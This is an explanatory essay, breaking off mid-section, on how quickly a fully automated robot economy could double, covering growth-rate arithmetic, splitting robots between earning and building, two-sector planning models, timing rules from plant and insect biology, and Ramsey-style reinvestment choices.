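# How fast a robot population that builds more robots can double

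## What it means for a robot population to double

The doubling time of a robot population is the time it takes for the number of robots to double. At present people design, staff and repair the factories that make robots, so the number of robots grows only as fast as human industry adds to it. Economists and AI researchers have asked what would happen if robots did all of that work. Some robots would earn revenue in ordinary jobs, others would build more robots, and the new robots would do the same, so the population would compound like money in a savings account. After ten years, a population that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger, one that doubles every three years is about ten times larger, and one that doubles every ten years is twice as large.

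### Growth rate and doubling time

A stock grows exponentially when its additions stay in proportion to its size. A factory that makes a million robots every year produces linear growth: the stock takes one year to grow from one million to two million, two more to reach four million, and another four to reach eight million. If the robots also build factories, so that yearly production grows in proportion to the stock, every doubling takes the same time.

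The growth rate, g, is the continuous rate at which the robot stock grows, per year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by g. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, the stock doubles in 0.693/0.6 = 1.16 years, or 14 months. At 0.69 per year, it doubles in one year. A stock that grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 is 82 percent larger after a year, because robots added in January are building more robots by February. A stock that grows 60 percent per year, compounded annually, takes almost 18 months to double.

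The same distinction produces a large gap in a table in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), which came from a NASA summer study of self-reproducing factories on the Moon. The "seed" factory weighs 100 tons and makes 100 tons of its own components a year. If each factory spends a full year on a copy, and the copy starts work only once it is complete, the number of factories doubles yearly and reaches 512 after ten working years, the first of which goes to setting up. If all the machines instead cooperate on the next copy, and every finished piece goes to work at once, the doubling time falls to about eight months with no change in the machines' productivity. The same ten years then yield 12,367 factories.

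### Four quantities that double at different paces

"Robots doubling" can refer to the number of robots in existence, the number made per year, or total physical output. People also confuse these with the time one robot takes to assemble another. A hypothetical economy shows how much these measures can differ. It starts with one million robots that never wear out, and robot production doubles every year. Robot-making is initially 1 percent of all physical output, and everything else grows by 3 percent a year.

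| Year | Robots made in the year | Robots at year's end | Total physical output (year 1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 million | 1.1 million | 100 |
| 2 | 0.2 million | 1.3 million | 104 |
| 3 | 0.4 million | 1.7 million | 109 |
| 4 | 0.8 million | 2.5 million | 116 |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 4.1 million | 127 |
| 6 | 3.2 million | 7.3 million | 147 |
| 7 | 6.4 million | 13.7 million | 182 |
| 8 | 12.8 million | 26.5 million | 250 |

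Robot production doubles every year from the start. The number of robots in existence takes nearly three and a half years to double for the first time, because early production is small compared with the million robots that already exist. By year 8 those original robots are a small share of the population, which is also nearly doubling every year. Total economic output takes more than six years to double, because robots account for only a small part of it for most of that time. The doubling of robot sales is therefore a poor guide to how soon the economy will double.

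Assembly time does not appear in the table, and it could stay at, say, 40 hours per robot throughout. If one robot can assemble another in 40 hours, the population can double every 40 hours only while somebody supplies enough motors, bearings, batteries and chips. Cutting assembly to 20 hours would not change the population's growth if the motors still arrived at the old rate. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a long row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The single working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which becomes an exact working duplicate. This "reproduction" takes seconds, but when the row runs out, growth falls back to the rate at which some other industry delivers robots without fuses.

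The stock, yearly production and total output double together only when every industry grows at the same rate. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays that computes growth rates from US industrial statistics, works with this case. Binder argues that a fast-growing economy eventually reaches this state wherever it starts, though he estimates that the transition from today's economy would take several years. A single doubling time for "the robot economy" normally describes that later state and can mislead if applied to the first few years.

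The doubling time also depends on what is counted. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production could grow, defines it by the number of robots and other physical actuators in the world, and finds that the latest doubling took six years (a growth rate of about 0.12). This count gives a warehouse cart the same weight as a mining excavator. The lunar study measured tons and Binder measures the value of equipment. Both are better guides to productive power, but value has the drawback that prices would move a great deal in an economy that changed this fast.

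### Why the whole system is the thing that reproduces

Freitas and Gilbreath record an old objection to self-reproducing machines: an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could ever build an assembly line. This is true of cars, and of most robots as well. Even a humanoid robot that can do any factory job needs a furnace to smelt ore. Making the robot takes steel, copper, plastics and electronics. The steel takes ore, coal and electricity, and the mine, steelworks and power station are themselves made of steel, concrete and machinery. The whole set of robots, factories, mines and power stations could reproduce together. For this reason, researchers at Forethought doubt that individual robots will ever copy themselves. They expect an array of machines across many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

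The lunar factory is a compact example because its designers had to list everything it would need. Robots would mine the soil and melt it into paving for the factory floor. A chemical plant would separate the soil into usable elements, a fabrication section would cast and cut parts, and an assembly section would join them. A computer would direct the work, and a roof of solar cells would supply the power. By the study's estimates, the assembly robots would weigh a little over one ton at most, the solar roof 22 tons, and the chemical plant between 15 and 76 tons. Even if the assembly robots could copy themselves overnight, the factory would not double until it had another chemical plant and another roof.

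Present-day industry, together with its workers, is already a self-reproducing system, since it makes all the kinds of machines it consists of. It reproduces slowly. The interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* puts the current doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years. The minimum size of a self-sufficient set of machines is much less clear, and Freitas and Gilbreath called it unknown. This matters less for a robot population on Earth than it did for a lunar seed, because the robots could start with existing mines, mills and power stations.

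### Capital, depreciation and reinvestment

In economics, capital means the durable things used in production. Robots are capital, and so are factories, steel mills, machine tools, power plants and computers. The steel bars made into robots are not capital, because production uses them up.

Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year and must be replaced before the stock can grow. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman explains that a firm might use a factory building for ten years and the equipment inside for five, so its accountants charge a fraction of the purchase price to each year. Binder points out that official depreciation figures also include obsolescence, the loss of value when a machine still runs but newer ones are better, and that this part would disappear in a model that holds technology fixed.

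Reinvestment means using output to make new capital instead of consuming it or paying it out. The growth rate depends on how much the capital produces, how fast it wears out, and how much of the output is reinvested. For illustration, suppose $1,000 of capital produces $1,000 of goods a year, a tenth of the capital wears out each year, and the owners put 70 percent of the output back into robots and factories. They add $700 of new capital, of which $100 replaces what wore out. The stock therefore grows by $600 a year per $1,000, a growth rate of 0.6, and doubles in 14 months. If the owners reinvest everything, the rate is 0.9 and the stock doubles in just over nine months. If they reinvest 10 percent, the new capital only replaces what wears out, so the stock doesn't grow even though the factories run at full capacity all year.

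This calculation leaves out construction delays and workers, and it treats all capital as identical and able to produce more of itself.

### The assumption of full automation

Leaving the workers out is a strong assumption. Full automation means that machines can do every task in production, including building and repairing machines. Without it, the human workforce limits how much capital is useful. Shulman argued to 80,000 Hours that when a country builds more factories with the same number of people, each factory has fewer workers, and the next factory is worth less than the last. The human population grows by only about 1 percent a year, so this limit rises slowly. If machines can replace the workers, every input that industry makes can expand together, and growth depends on how long the machinery takes to reproduce itself. Land, ores and sunlight become the limits later.

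An economy can still double quickly when automation is incomplete, at least in the model in Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Before machines can replace people, a quarter of the value of output depends on human labour and the economy doubles every 16 years. When that share falls to zero, the doubling time drops to 18 months. When it stops at 5 percent, because customers insist on a human for certain services, the doubling time is 27 months, so the remaining human jobs slow growth by about a third. In this model, though, one input can partly make up for another. A task that only people can do, and that every robot factory needs done, would limit growth more than those services do.

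Full automation is an assumption about what machines can do. Binder argues that economists who expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics". He grants that current humanoid robots may lack the dexterity and intelligence for the work, but expects advanced AI to solve this straightforwardly. His growth calculations neither support that expectation nor depend on it, since they describe what would follow if full automation were achieved. The assumption also does not settle what people would choose. Forethought notes that humans might decide against automating all physical labour, and the owners of a fully automated industry could still spend its output on something other than more industry.

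### Where the question came from

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to ask whether a machine could copy itself. He sketched one that floats in a sea of spare parts, picks out and joins the pieces its instruction tape calls for, and then copies the tape. He later proved the logic sound in an abstract grid of cells, without considering speed. In the summer of 1980 a NASA group at Santa Clara turned the idea into an engineering sketch, choosing one year per copy as a working figure and sizing the factory to fit. In 2001 Hanson used a standard economic growth model in which machines can replace workers. Most of the speed in his result comes from computer prices halving every two years; with that price held constant in his equation, growth falls back to about 4 percent a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models in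 which capital can "self-replicate". In interviews that Patel published in 2023 and 80,000 Hours in 2024, Shulman asked directly how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce an equal set. Forethought made rough estimates from factory data and robot prices in 2025, and Binder's 2026 calculation covers the supply chains of some 400 industries. These recent estimates mostly fall between a few months and a few years per doubling.

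## Dividing robots between earning and building

The doubling time depends on how the owner splits the robot fleet between working for paying customers and assembling new robots, a choice that the example of $1,000 of capital leaves out. Some robots have to earn the money for motors and batteries while others assemble those parts into new robots.

### The best split

Suppose one owner runs the fleet and buys parts from outside firms at a fixed price. Six quantities describe the situation:

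- b is the share of robots that build. The rest, 1 − b, earn.
- L is the labour that goes into one new robot, in robot-years. A robot-year is the work one robot does in a year.
- M is the cost of the parts for one new robot, in dollars.
- w is what an earning robot brings in per year, in dollars, after paying for its power and repairs.
- r is the share of that revenue that the owner reinvests.
- d is the share of robots that wears out each year.

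For each robot in the fleet, the builders supply b robot-years of labour a year, which is enough to assemble b/L new robots. The earning robots bring in (1 − b)w dollars, and the reinvested part of this pays for (1 − b)rw/M sets of parts. A new robot needs both labour and parts, so the number of new robots per existing robot per year is the smaller of b/L and (1 − b)rw/M. Moving robots from earning to building raises b/L and lowers (1 − b)rw/M. The fleet therefore grows fastest where the two are equal, which happens at

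b = rwL / (M + rwL).

At this split the fleet adds rw/(M + rwL) new robots per robot per year. Subtracting wear gives the growth rate:

g = rw / (M + rwL) − d.

The same answer follows more quickly from counting the robot-years each new robot requires. Building it takes L robot-years. Its parts cost M dollars, and each earning robot contributes rw dollars a year, so paying for the parts takes M/(rw) robot-years. The fleet should therefore divide its time between building and earning in the ratio L to M/(rw). A new robot requires L + M/(rw) robot-years in total, and the growth rate before wear is one divided by that sum.

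### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot can earn $50,000 a year, contains $40,000 of bought parts and takes 0.2 robot-years (about ten weeks) of labour to build, and that 10 percent of the fleet wears out each year. If the owner reinvests all the revenue, paying for a new robot's parts takes 40,000/50,000 = 0.8 robot-years of earning. Building it takes another 0.2, so each new robot requires one robot-year of work. The fleet grows fastest with 20 percent of its robots building and 80 percent earning. It then adds one new robot per existing robot per year and loses 0.1 to wear, so it grows at a rate of 0.9 per year and doubles in 0.693/0.9 = 0.77 years, or about nine months.

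The $1,000 example gave the same rate under full reinvestment because a robot's yearly output equals its cost in both cases. Here, a robot costs $50,000, made up of $40,000 in parts and labour that could have earned $10,000, and it produces $50,000 a year.

Other splits do worse, some of them much worse:

| Share of robots building | New robots the labour allows (per 1,000 robots per year) | New robots the parts allow (per 1,000 robots per year) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
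|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 1,188 | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 500 | 1,125 | 0.40 | 21 months |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 9 months |
| 30% | 1,500 | 875 | 0.78 | 11 months |
| 50% | 2,500 | 625 | 0.53 | 16 months |
| 80% | 4,000 | 250 | 0.15 | 4.6 years |

If half of a 1,000-robot fleet is building, the builders could assemble 2,500 robots a year, but the fleet earns only enough to buy parts for 625, so the builders are idle three quarters of the time. If 5 percent is building, the fleet earns $47.5 million a year, but the builders can use only $10 million worth of parts. The other $37.5 million doesn't add to growth unless the owner can hire assembly labour elsewhere or buy finished robots.

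Having too few builders slows growth more than having too many. The doubling time rises from nine months to 21 if the share of robots that build is ten percentage points too low, but only to 11 if it is ten points too high. This is because assembly labour is a small part of a robot's cost, so each missing builder delays the assembly of many parts. An owner who is unsure how much labour a robot takes should therefore err towards too many builders.

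If the owner reinvests only half the revenue, the parts for a new robot take 1.6 robot-years of earning instead of 0.8, and the whole robot takes 1.8 robot-years. The best share of builders falls to 0.2/1.8 = 11 percent, because there are fewer parts to assemble. The growth rate is 1/1.8 − 0.1 = 0.46 per year, and the fleet doubles in about 18 months. If the owner left 20 percent of the robots building, doubling would take 21 months. Growth stops when the reinvested share of revenue drops to about 8 percent. Because the builders' work also goes back into the fleet, reinvesting half of revenue amounts to reinvesting 56 percent of output.

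The robot-year price also shows where an improvement would help most. With full reinvestment, halving the assembly labour from 0.2 to 0.1 robot-years cuts the doubling time from nine months to eight. Halving the cost of the parts instead cuts it to five months, because parts make up four fifths of a robot's cost.

### Robots that earn also feed growth

At the best split, 80 of every 100 robots do work unrelated to robots, such as cleaning hotels or picking fruit, and the other 20 work in robot factories. The fleet still doubles in nine months because the money the 80 earn is used to buy motors for new robots, so they contribute to growth too.

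Whether a robot counts as earning or building also depends on who owns the companies that make the parts. Suppose the cost of parts consists entirely of robot labour at $50,000 a year, and the fleet's owner buys those companies. The owner no longer pays for parts, but building a robot now takes 1.0 robot-years instead of 0.2. Every robot in the enlarged fleet now counts as a builder, but the fleet still doubles in nine months because the same kinds of machines are doing the same work as before.

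Doubling slows when some of the robots' output isn't reinvested in making more robots, as when the owner pays dividends or lets revenue pile up unspent. It also slows when the split between earning and building is unbalanced, so that builders run short of parts or there are too few builders to use the parts available. Whether a robot builds other robots on a welding line or earns money in a hotel affects the doubling time only in these two ways.

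This assumes that outside firms will sell as many parts as the fleet can pay for, at an unchanged price. That is reasonable for a fleet of a thousand robots, which would buy $40 million of parts a year. A fleet of 100 million robots growing at the same pace would buy $4 trillion of parts a year. Its suppliers could not make that many parts in their existing factories, so they would have to double their capacity each time the fleet doubled. The robots would also compete with one another for customers, which would probably reduce revenue per robot.

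### Growth without outside suppliers

Once a robot fleet makes up most of the economy, it can no longer rely on selling services such as hotel cleaning to outsiders and buying motors from them. Economists studied this situation long before robots, in countries that wanted to industrialise quickly but could import little machinery. The Soviet engineering economist G. A. Feldman set out the first model in 1928, and the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis arrived at it independently in *Some observations on the process of growth of national income* (1953).

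In *National Income and Its Growth*, the opening part of his 1928 work, Feldman divided the economy into two sectors by purpose. One produces whatever keeps consumption at its present level, including cotton, yarn and replacements for worn looms. The other produces additional capital for both sectors. He assumed that existing equipment cannot move between sectors, since a loom, for example, cannot be used to build a rolling mill. He also assumed a surplus of workers, so that only capital was scarce. This second assumption holds almost by definition under full automation, because robots supply the labour and are themselves capital.

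*Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital* (Weitzman 1971) gives the simplest form of the model. Each dollar of capital produces β dollars of output a year, in either sector. A share λ of all new capital goes back to the sector that makes capital, and the rest goes to the consumer sector. The capital-making sector then grows at the rate λβ, which reaches its maximum of β when the sector keeps all the capital it makes (λ = 1). Feldman derived this limit in *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth*. If capital produces its own value every year (β = 1), the fastest possible doubling time is 0.69 years.

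The consumer sector does not appear in that limit, which applies to the economy as a whole. The hotel-cleaning example is consistent with this because it concerns a single fleet, which can turn its wages into motors because somebody else has the capacity to make them. If the motor factories are already running at full capacity, the fleet can only outbid other buyers. It grows faster and they grow more slowly, but total motor production stays the same until someone builds another factory. Paid work therefore speeds up growth across the economy only if the money draws more capacity into making capital goods.

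Feldman works through a case in which too much new capital goes to consumption. The consumer sector has 4.7 times as much capital as the capital-making sector, and planners want consumption to rise by 20 percent a year. The capital-making sector can produce just enough for one year of this growth if it adds nothing to its own capital. By the next year the ratio has risen to 5.65, and the planners could raise consumption by another 20 percent only by using up the machines that make machines.

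To see the effect of the split over time, suppose an economy has 100 robots that never wear out. Ten each make one robot per year, and the other 90 make consumer goods. The robots cannot change jobs, so the planners decide only what each new robot will do.

| Share of new robots that go into robot-making | Consumer output after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 110 | 159 | 346 |
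| 50% | 107 | 202 | 1,564 |
| 90% | 96 | 189 | 9,092 |

Consumer output starts at 90. The lowest reinvestment share gives the most consumer output after two years, the middle share gives the most after five, and the highest share gives by far the most after ten. The best share depends on when the planners want the goods.

Planners also can't choose just any steady growth rate from the start. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, Feldman's second theorem is that steady growth requires planners to divide investment between the sectors in the same proportion as the sectors' existing capital. In the example, this means putting a tenth of the new robots into robot-making. Both sectors then grow at a rate of 0.1 and double only every seven years. To grow faster, the economy has to go through a period in which the two sectors grow at different rates.

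Weitzman describes the best way through that period for a society that prefers to consume sooner and values each additional dollar of consumption less. All new capital goes to whichever sector is too small until the proportions are right, and then both sectors grow together. In a poor country that wants to industrialise, the capital-making sector is too small, so consumption stays flat while that sector compounds. In one of Weitzman's examples, an economy initially invests 5 percent of its output and would ideally invest 30 percent. Its capital-making sector has to grow about eightfold, or three doublings, before consumption starts to rise. This takes 2.1 years if each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year, and a little over six years if producing that dollar requires three dollars of capital. Afterwards the economy grows at 30 percent of the maximum rate, because 70 percent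 of its output goes to consumption.

Indian planners used the model to choose a split between capital goods and consumer goods that would meet a growth target of about 5 percent a year, according to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. The volume also compares two forecasts of India's national income in 1965–66. The two-sector model gave 188.9 billion rupees, and the much more detailed calculations behind the Third Five Year Plan gave 190.0 billion. The difference of less than 1 percent suggests that a two-sector model can replace a more detailed one for forecasting a total. But both numbers were forecasts, so their agreement isn't evidence that either was right.

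### Earning as much as possible by a fixed date

Feldman accepted making machines for the sake of more machines only as a temporary phase, with higher consumption to follow. The question of when to end that phase has an exact answer if the owner has a deadline. Suppose the owner wants as much total revenue as possible within five years, after which the robots are worthless. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the robots make their own parts and don't wear out. In one year, a robot can either build one complete robot or earn one robot-year of revenue, and it can switch jobs at any time. The payback time, which is the time a machine needs to produce what it cost, is one year.

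A robot that spends a day earning brings its owner a day's revenue. If it spends the day building instead, the owner gets 1/365 of a new robot, which can earn until the deadline. With three years left, that fraction of a robot will bring in three days' revenue, so building is better. With six months left, it will bring in half a day's revenue, so earning is better. The two are equal when exactly one year is left. The same reasoning works for any payback time, so the owner does best by having every robot build until the time left equals the payback time, and then having every robot earn.

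Given five years and a one-year payback time, the fleet builds for four years, growing by a factor of e⁴ (about 55), and then earns for the final year.

| Plan | Revenue over five years, in robot-years per initial robot |
|---|---|
| Every robot earns from the start | 5 |
| Half build and half earn throughout | 11 |
| 73% build and 27% earn throughout (the best constant split) | 14 |
| Every robot builds for four years, then every robot earns | 55 |

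At $50,000 per robot-year, the owner who switches collects about $2.7 million for each initial robot, while the owner who never builds collects $250,000. Splitting the fleet evenly yields only a fifth as much as switching, because at almost every moment half of the robots are doing the less valuable job.

Switching from building to earning at some point matters more than choosing the exact date. Switching at the best time yields 55 robot-years, compared with 50 if the owner switches six months early and 45 if the owner switches six months late. Payback time has a much larger effect. If it is two years instead of one, the total falls from 55 robot-years to 9. If it is six months, the total rises to about 4,000, although the assumption of unlimited customers would soon fail at that growth rate. If the payback time is longer than the five years available, the owner should never build.

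Wear changes the rule only slightly. When 10 percent of the robots wear out each year, the owner should switch from building to earning about 12.6 months before the deadline instead of 12, because a robot built late may not last until the end. The total drops from 55 robot-years to 35, mostly because the fleet grows more slowly before the switch.

### The same problem in plants and insect colonies

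Biologists solved this problem in the 1970s. An annual plant can use the sugars it makes to grow more leaves, which make more sugar, or to produce seed, which it must do before the growing season ends. Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, showed that a plant with a season of known length produces the most seed if it puts everything into growth up to a certain date and everything into seed afterwards.

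Cohen's date follows the payback rule with one adjustment. The plant should switch when the time left equals the time its body needs to produce its own weight, less an allowance for leaf material it can recycle into seed at the end. Suppose a plant produces its own weight in 20 days, half of it is leaf, and a fifth of the leaf weight ends up in seed. The plant should then switch 18 days before the end of the season instead of 20.

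The recycled leaves are like a robot's resale value. If the owner can sell each robot at the deadline for as much as it earns in three months, building remains worthwhile until nine months before the end. If robots sell for their full cost, the owner should keep building until the deadline and then sell the whole fleet. The five-year result therefore depends heavily on the robots being worthless afterwards, which could happen if a much better model were due or a lease on the site ran out.

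Macevicz and Oster (1976) found the same pattern for insect colonies that live for one year. Such a colony can raise workers, which gather more food, or queens and males, which found the next generation of colonies. It produces the most queens and males if it raises only workers until about one generation before the season ends, then only queens and males. Field observations appeared to agree, but later researchers found several species that raise workers and queens at the same time, which the simple model rules out.

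### When the switch should be gradual

The usual explanation for those species is that seasons vary in length. A colony that waits for the ideal date leaves no offspring if the frost comes early, and raising a few queens in advance insures against that. Cohen found that plants should also make the transition gradually when the length of the season is random, and more gradually the more the length varies. Whether a robot owner needs similar insurance depends on their attitude to risk. An owner who cares only about average revenue should still move every robot at once, though perhaps on a different date, because at any moment one of the two jobs is worth more on average. An owner who would be ruined by a year without revenue should have some robots earning early.

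All-or-nothing switching also depends on each robot earning the same amount no matter how many others are earning. If revenue per robot falls as more robots take paid work, the first few earn the most, and it can be worth having them earn from the beginning. Weitzman's society similarly ends up with a steady mix because it values the first dollar of consumption more than the last.

Borrowing lets a fleet use more of its robots for building. In the fleet that buys its parts for $40,000, 80 percent of the robots were earning only to pay for the parts. If a loan covered the parts, every robot could build. The growth rate would be 1/0.2 − 0.1 = 4.9, and the fleet would double in about seven weeks until the lenders or the parts suppliers reached their limit. An owner who can borrow against future revenue can also start spending on the first day, long before any robot takes a paid job.

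Finally, suppose that builders can never earn and earning robots can never build, as in Feldman's economy. The owner starts with one builder and the same five-year deadline, and can only choose which kind of robot to make. With two years left, a new earning robot will bring in two robot-years of revenue. A new builder would also add two robot-years, because it could make two earning robots that would each work for one year on average. The owner should therefore stop making builders two years before the deadline, rather than one year before it as with robots that can switch. The total is 40 robot-years of revenue instead of 55.

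Real equipment lies between these extremes. A general-purpose robot could switch between welding and cleaning, but a rolling mill can only roll metal. Weitzman points out that much capital can help make either capital or consumer goods without conversion: a railway can carry building materials or flour, and a power station can supply either kind of factory. Society could therefore speed up capital-making at once by redirecting these shared inputs, though this would leave some consumer-goods factories idle.

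Weitzman doubted that this would usually be worth it. If shared inputs make up half the value of consumer goods, freeing one dollar of them means giving up two dollars of consumption. With his figures of 5 percent of output for initial investment and 30 percent for desired investment, that loss is too large, and the economy should direct only its new capital towards growth. If general-purpose robots did most of the work of making both consumer and capital goods, though, shared inputs might make up nine tenths of the value of consumer goods, and freeing a dollar of them would mean giving up only $1.11 of consumption. Under Weitzman's condition, with the other figures unchanged, it would then be worth moving robots out of consumer work immediately in any economy that starts out investing less than about 23 percent of its output.

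## How much of the output would be reinvested

People today consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital, as Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. A robot economy that reinvested as little would grow slowly. Suppose its capital could grow at 0.6 per year if owners reinvested all net output, which is what remains after replacing worn-out machines. If they reinvest half of it, capital grows at 0.3 per year and doubles in 2.3 years. If they reinvest a tenth, it grows at 0.06 per year and takes almost 12 years to double.

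Present saving habits are a poor guide to how much owners would reinvest, because they formed while extra machines were worth little without extra workers. Full automation removes that limit. Owners who can earn 60 percent a year instead of 5 have a strong reason to save more, but they also expect to be rich soon, which is a reason to consume more now.

### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation should save. The modern version of his rule weighs the two reasons against each other with two numbers. Impatience, ρ, is the yearly rate at which people discount later enjoyment simply because it comes later; Groth (2010), in *The Ramsey Model*, also calls it the rate of time preference. Aversion to uneven consumption over time, η, is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to people when their consumption rises by 1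 percent. If η is 1.5, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar about 35 percent as much as before. With G as the maximum growth rate, the best growth rate is

g = (G − ρ) / η.

If the maximum growth rate is 0.6 per year, impatience is 0.1 and aversion is 1.5, the economy grows at (0.6 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.33 per year. It reinvests 0.33/0.6 = 56 percent of net output and doubles in 2.1 years, compared with 1.2 years at the maximum rate. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, total investment, including replacement, is 62 percent of gross output.

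This rate is best because consuming a dollar now and investing it for ten years are equally good choices. At a return of 0.6 per year, the invested dollar grows to $403. By then people are 28 times as rich, so each dollar is worth only 1/148 as much to them, and ten years of impatience divides its value by another 2.7. Since 148 × 2.7 is about 403, the fall in each dollar's value cancels the growth. If people saved more, they would be even richer in ten years, and the later dollars would be worth too little to justify consuming less now. If they saved less, they would gain by saving more.

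Economists use the same relation to decide how heavily to weigh the future costs of climate change. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* writes it as r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate and δ is impatience. Setting r equal to G and solving for g gives the growth rule.

Ramsey assumed no impatience. The Royal Economic Society's *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* quotes his original rule, in which saving times the value of an extra dollar equals the gap between present enjoyment and the highest possible enjoyment. With an aversion of 1.5, a nation that follows this rule saves two dollars for every dollar it consumes. Its economy grows at 0.4 per year and doubles in 1.7 years.

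### Values for impatience and aversion

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies the rule to the maximum rates he calculates for a fully automated US economy. If plants operate around the clock with realistic downtime, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.2. If they never stop, growth falls from 0.95 to 0.57, and the doubling time rises from nine months to 1.2 years. With impatience of 0.1 and aversion of 1.5, the rule gives both reduced growth rates to within rounding.

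The evidence he cites puts aversion between about 1 and 2. Chetty (2006) inferred it from how people's working hours respond to pay, and argued that high values are hard to justify. Drupp and colleagues (2018) asked more than 200 economists what value to use in Ramsey models. The most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. Their answers reflect what experts think a planner should assume, which may differ from how owners of robots would behave. Estimates from working hours are also limited here because they come from people whose incomes vary by ordinary amounts, and nobody has observed how much a population values an extra dollar after becoming 28 times richer in a decade.

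The table gives the reinvested share of net output and the doubling time for a maximum rate of 0.6.

| Aversion | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Impatience 0.02 | Impatience 0.1 | Impatience 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97%, 1.2 years | 83%, 1.4 years | 50%, 2.3 years |
| 1.35 | 39% | 72%, 1.6 years | 62%, 1.9 years | 37%, 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 35% | 64%, 1.8 years | 56%, 2.1 years | 33%, 3.5 years |
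| 2 | 25% | 48%, 2.4 years | 42%, 2.8 years | 25%, 4.6 years |

Impatience of 0.1 is high by ordinary standards. If capital earned 5 percent a year, as it roughly might today, people that impatient would let their consumption shrink by about 3 percent a year. With impatience of 0.01, consumption would grow by 2.7 percent a year, which is much closer to what happens. A higher value makes sense if people fear losing everything, because a constant 9 percent yearly risk of total destruction affects saving as much as adding 0.09 to impatience. Binder says impatience could matter if rapid automation brings political instability or a risk of catastrophe. In calmer conditions he expects impatience to be small, which would make the reinvested share close to 1/η, or two thirds when η is 1.5.

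In his later essay, Binder sets the rule aside and supposes that owners reinvest half of output. The economy and the flow of goods to consumers then both double every 20 months. This is faster than the 2.2 years above even though the reinvested share is slightly lower, so the calculation must use a higher maximum growth rate, about 0.83 per year. The lower maximum of 0.59 allows for construction delays and costlier mining.

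Binder has little confidence in any of these shares. The second essay of *The AI Industrial Explosion* says there is "no good reason to trust any particular model of savings" in an economy changing this fast. A military race would raise saving, while attractive new consumer goods or fear about the future would lower it. He also finds that reinvesting more than about 70 percent doesn't speed up growth in the first years, because the industries that make capital goods are still too small to use the extra money.

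### Competition between savers

The Ramsey rule describes one planner deciding for an isolated economy. Binder objects that real countries, firms and individuals compete, and that when returns are high, those who save most can overtake the others within a few years. In his example, two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. One does so, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After two years the first has 5 times its original output and the second has 2.2 times, so the first is a little more than twice as large. No country can consume nothing, but one that reinvested 90 percent would still be 1.9 times as large as its rival.

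Giving up consumption for a short time is also a smaller sacrifice than it appears. If the country that reinvested everything goes back to reinvesting half after two years, its total consumption since the start overtakes its rival's 11 months later and stays ahead permanently.

The average reinvested share across the two countries would rise even if neither changed its behaviour. It starts at 75 percent and reaches 94 percent after five years, because by then most of the output belongs to the country that reinvests everything. The rise takes much longer if those who reinvest everything start small. If they own 1 percent of all capital and everyone else reinvests half, they need 11.5 years to own as much as everyone else combined.

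The example assumes that the two countries don't invest in each other, don't agree to hold back and don't seize property. If foreigners can build factories in the country that saves half, its factories may multiply as fast as anyone's, but foreigners will own more and more of them. The country's output then no longer falls behind, but its citizens' wealth still does. Total growth is the same, because cross-border investment changes where savings go, not how much is saved. The argument about overtaking therefore applies to wealth if countries can invest in each other, and to industrial and military capacity if they can't.

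In his interview with Forethought, Binder doubts that an agreement to hold back growth could last. If one US state bans the robots, he argues, the industry moves to a neighboring state. If the United States and China both give them up, they still have to stop every other country, and the temptation to build them never goes away. His examples are bans, though, and an agreement to reinvest half of output would be easier to keep because everyone would still be getting rich. A country that secretly switched from half to full reinvestment would be 22 percent ahead of the others after six months and more than twice as large after two years, so the agreement would depend on how soon the others noticed and what they could do about it.

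If owners expect confiscation to take a tenth of their capital every year, their return falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Under the Ramsey rule, with the same impatience and aversion, they would then choose growth of 0.27 a year, doubling their capital in 2.6 years. If they expect to lose three tenths a year, doubling would take 5.2 years. The economy as a whole may slow less than this, since a government that takes robots can use them to build more robots.

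A country may also arm itself because it fears that its neighbour will seize its factories. Weapons don't make robots, so the growth calculation counts them as consumption. If both countries in Binder's example spend 30 percent of net output on weapons, neither can grow faster than 0.56. A country that expects war next year should make weapons now, but one that expects war in ten years should build factories first, for the same reason that an owner with a distant deadline has robots build before they earn. So rivalry raises the reinvested share most when the danger is some years away. The notes to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raise the possibility that authoritarian regimes would have a structural advantage. One reason could be that they find it easier to hold down consumption.

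### Whether anyone would buy the output

Another objection is that people want only so many washing machines and other goods, so factory owners would eventually have no reason to expand.

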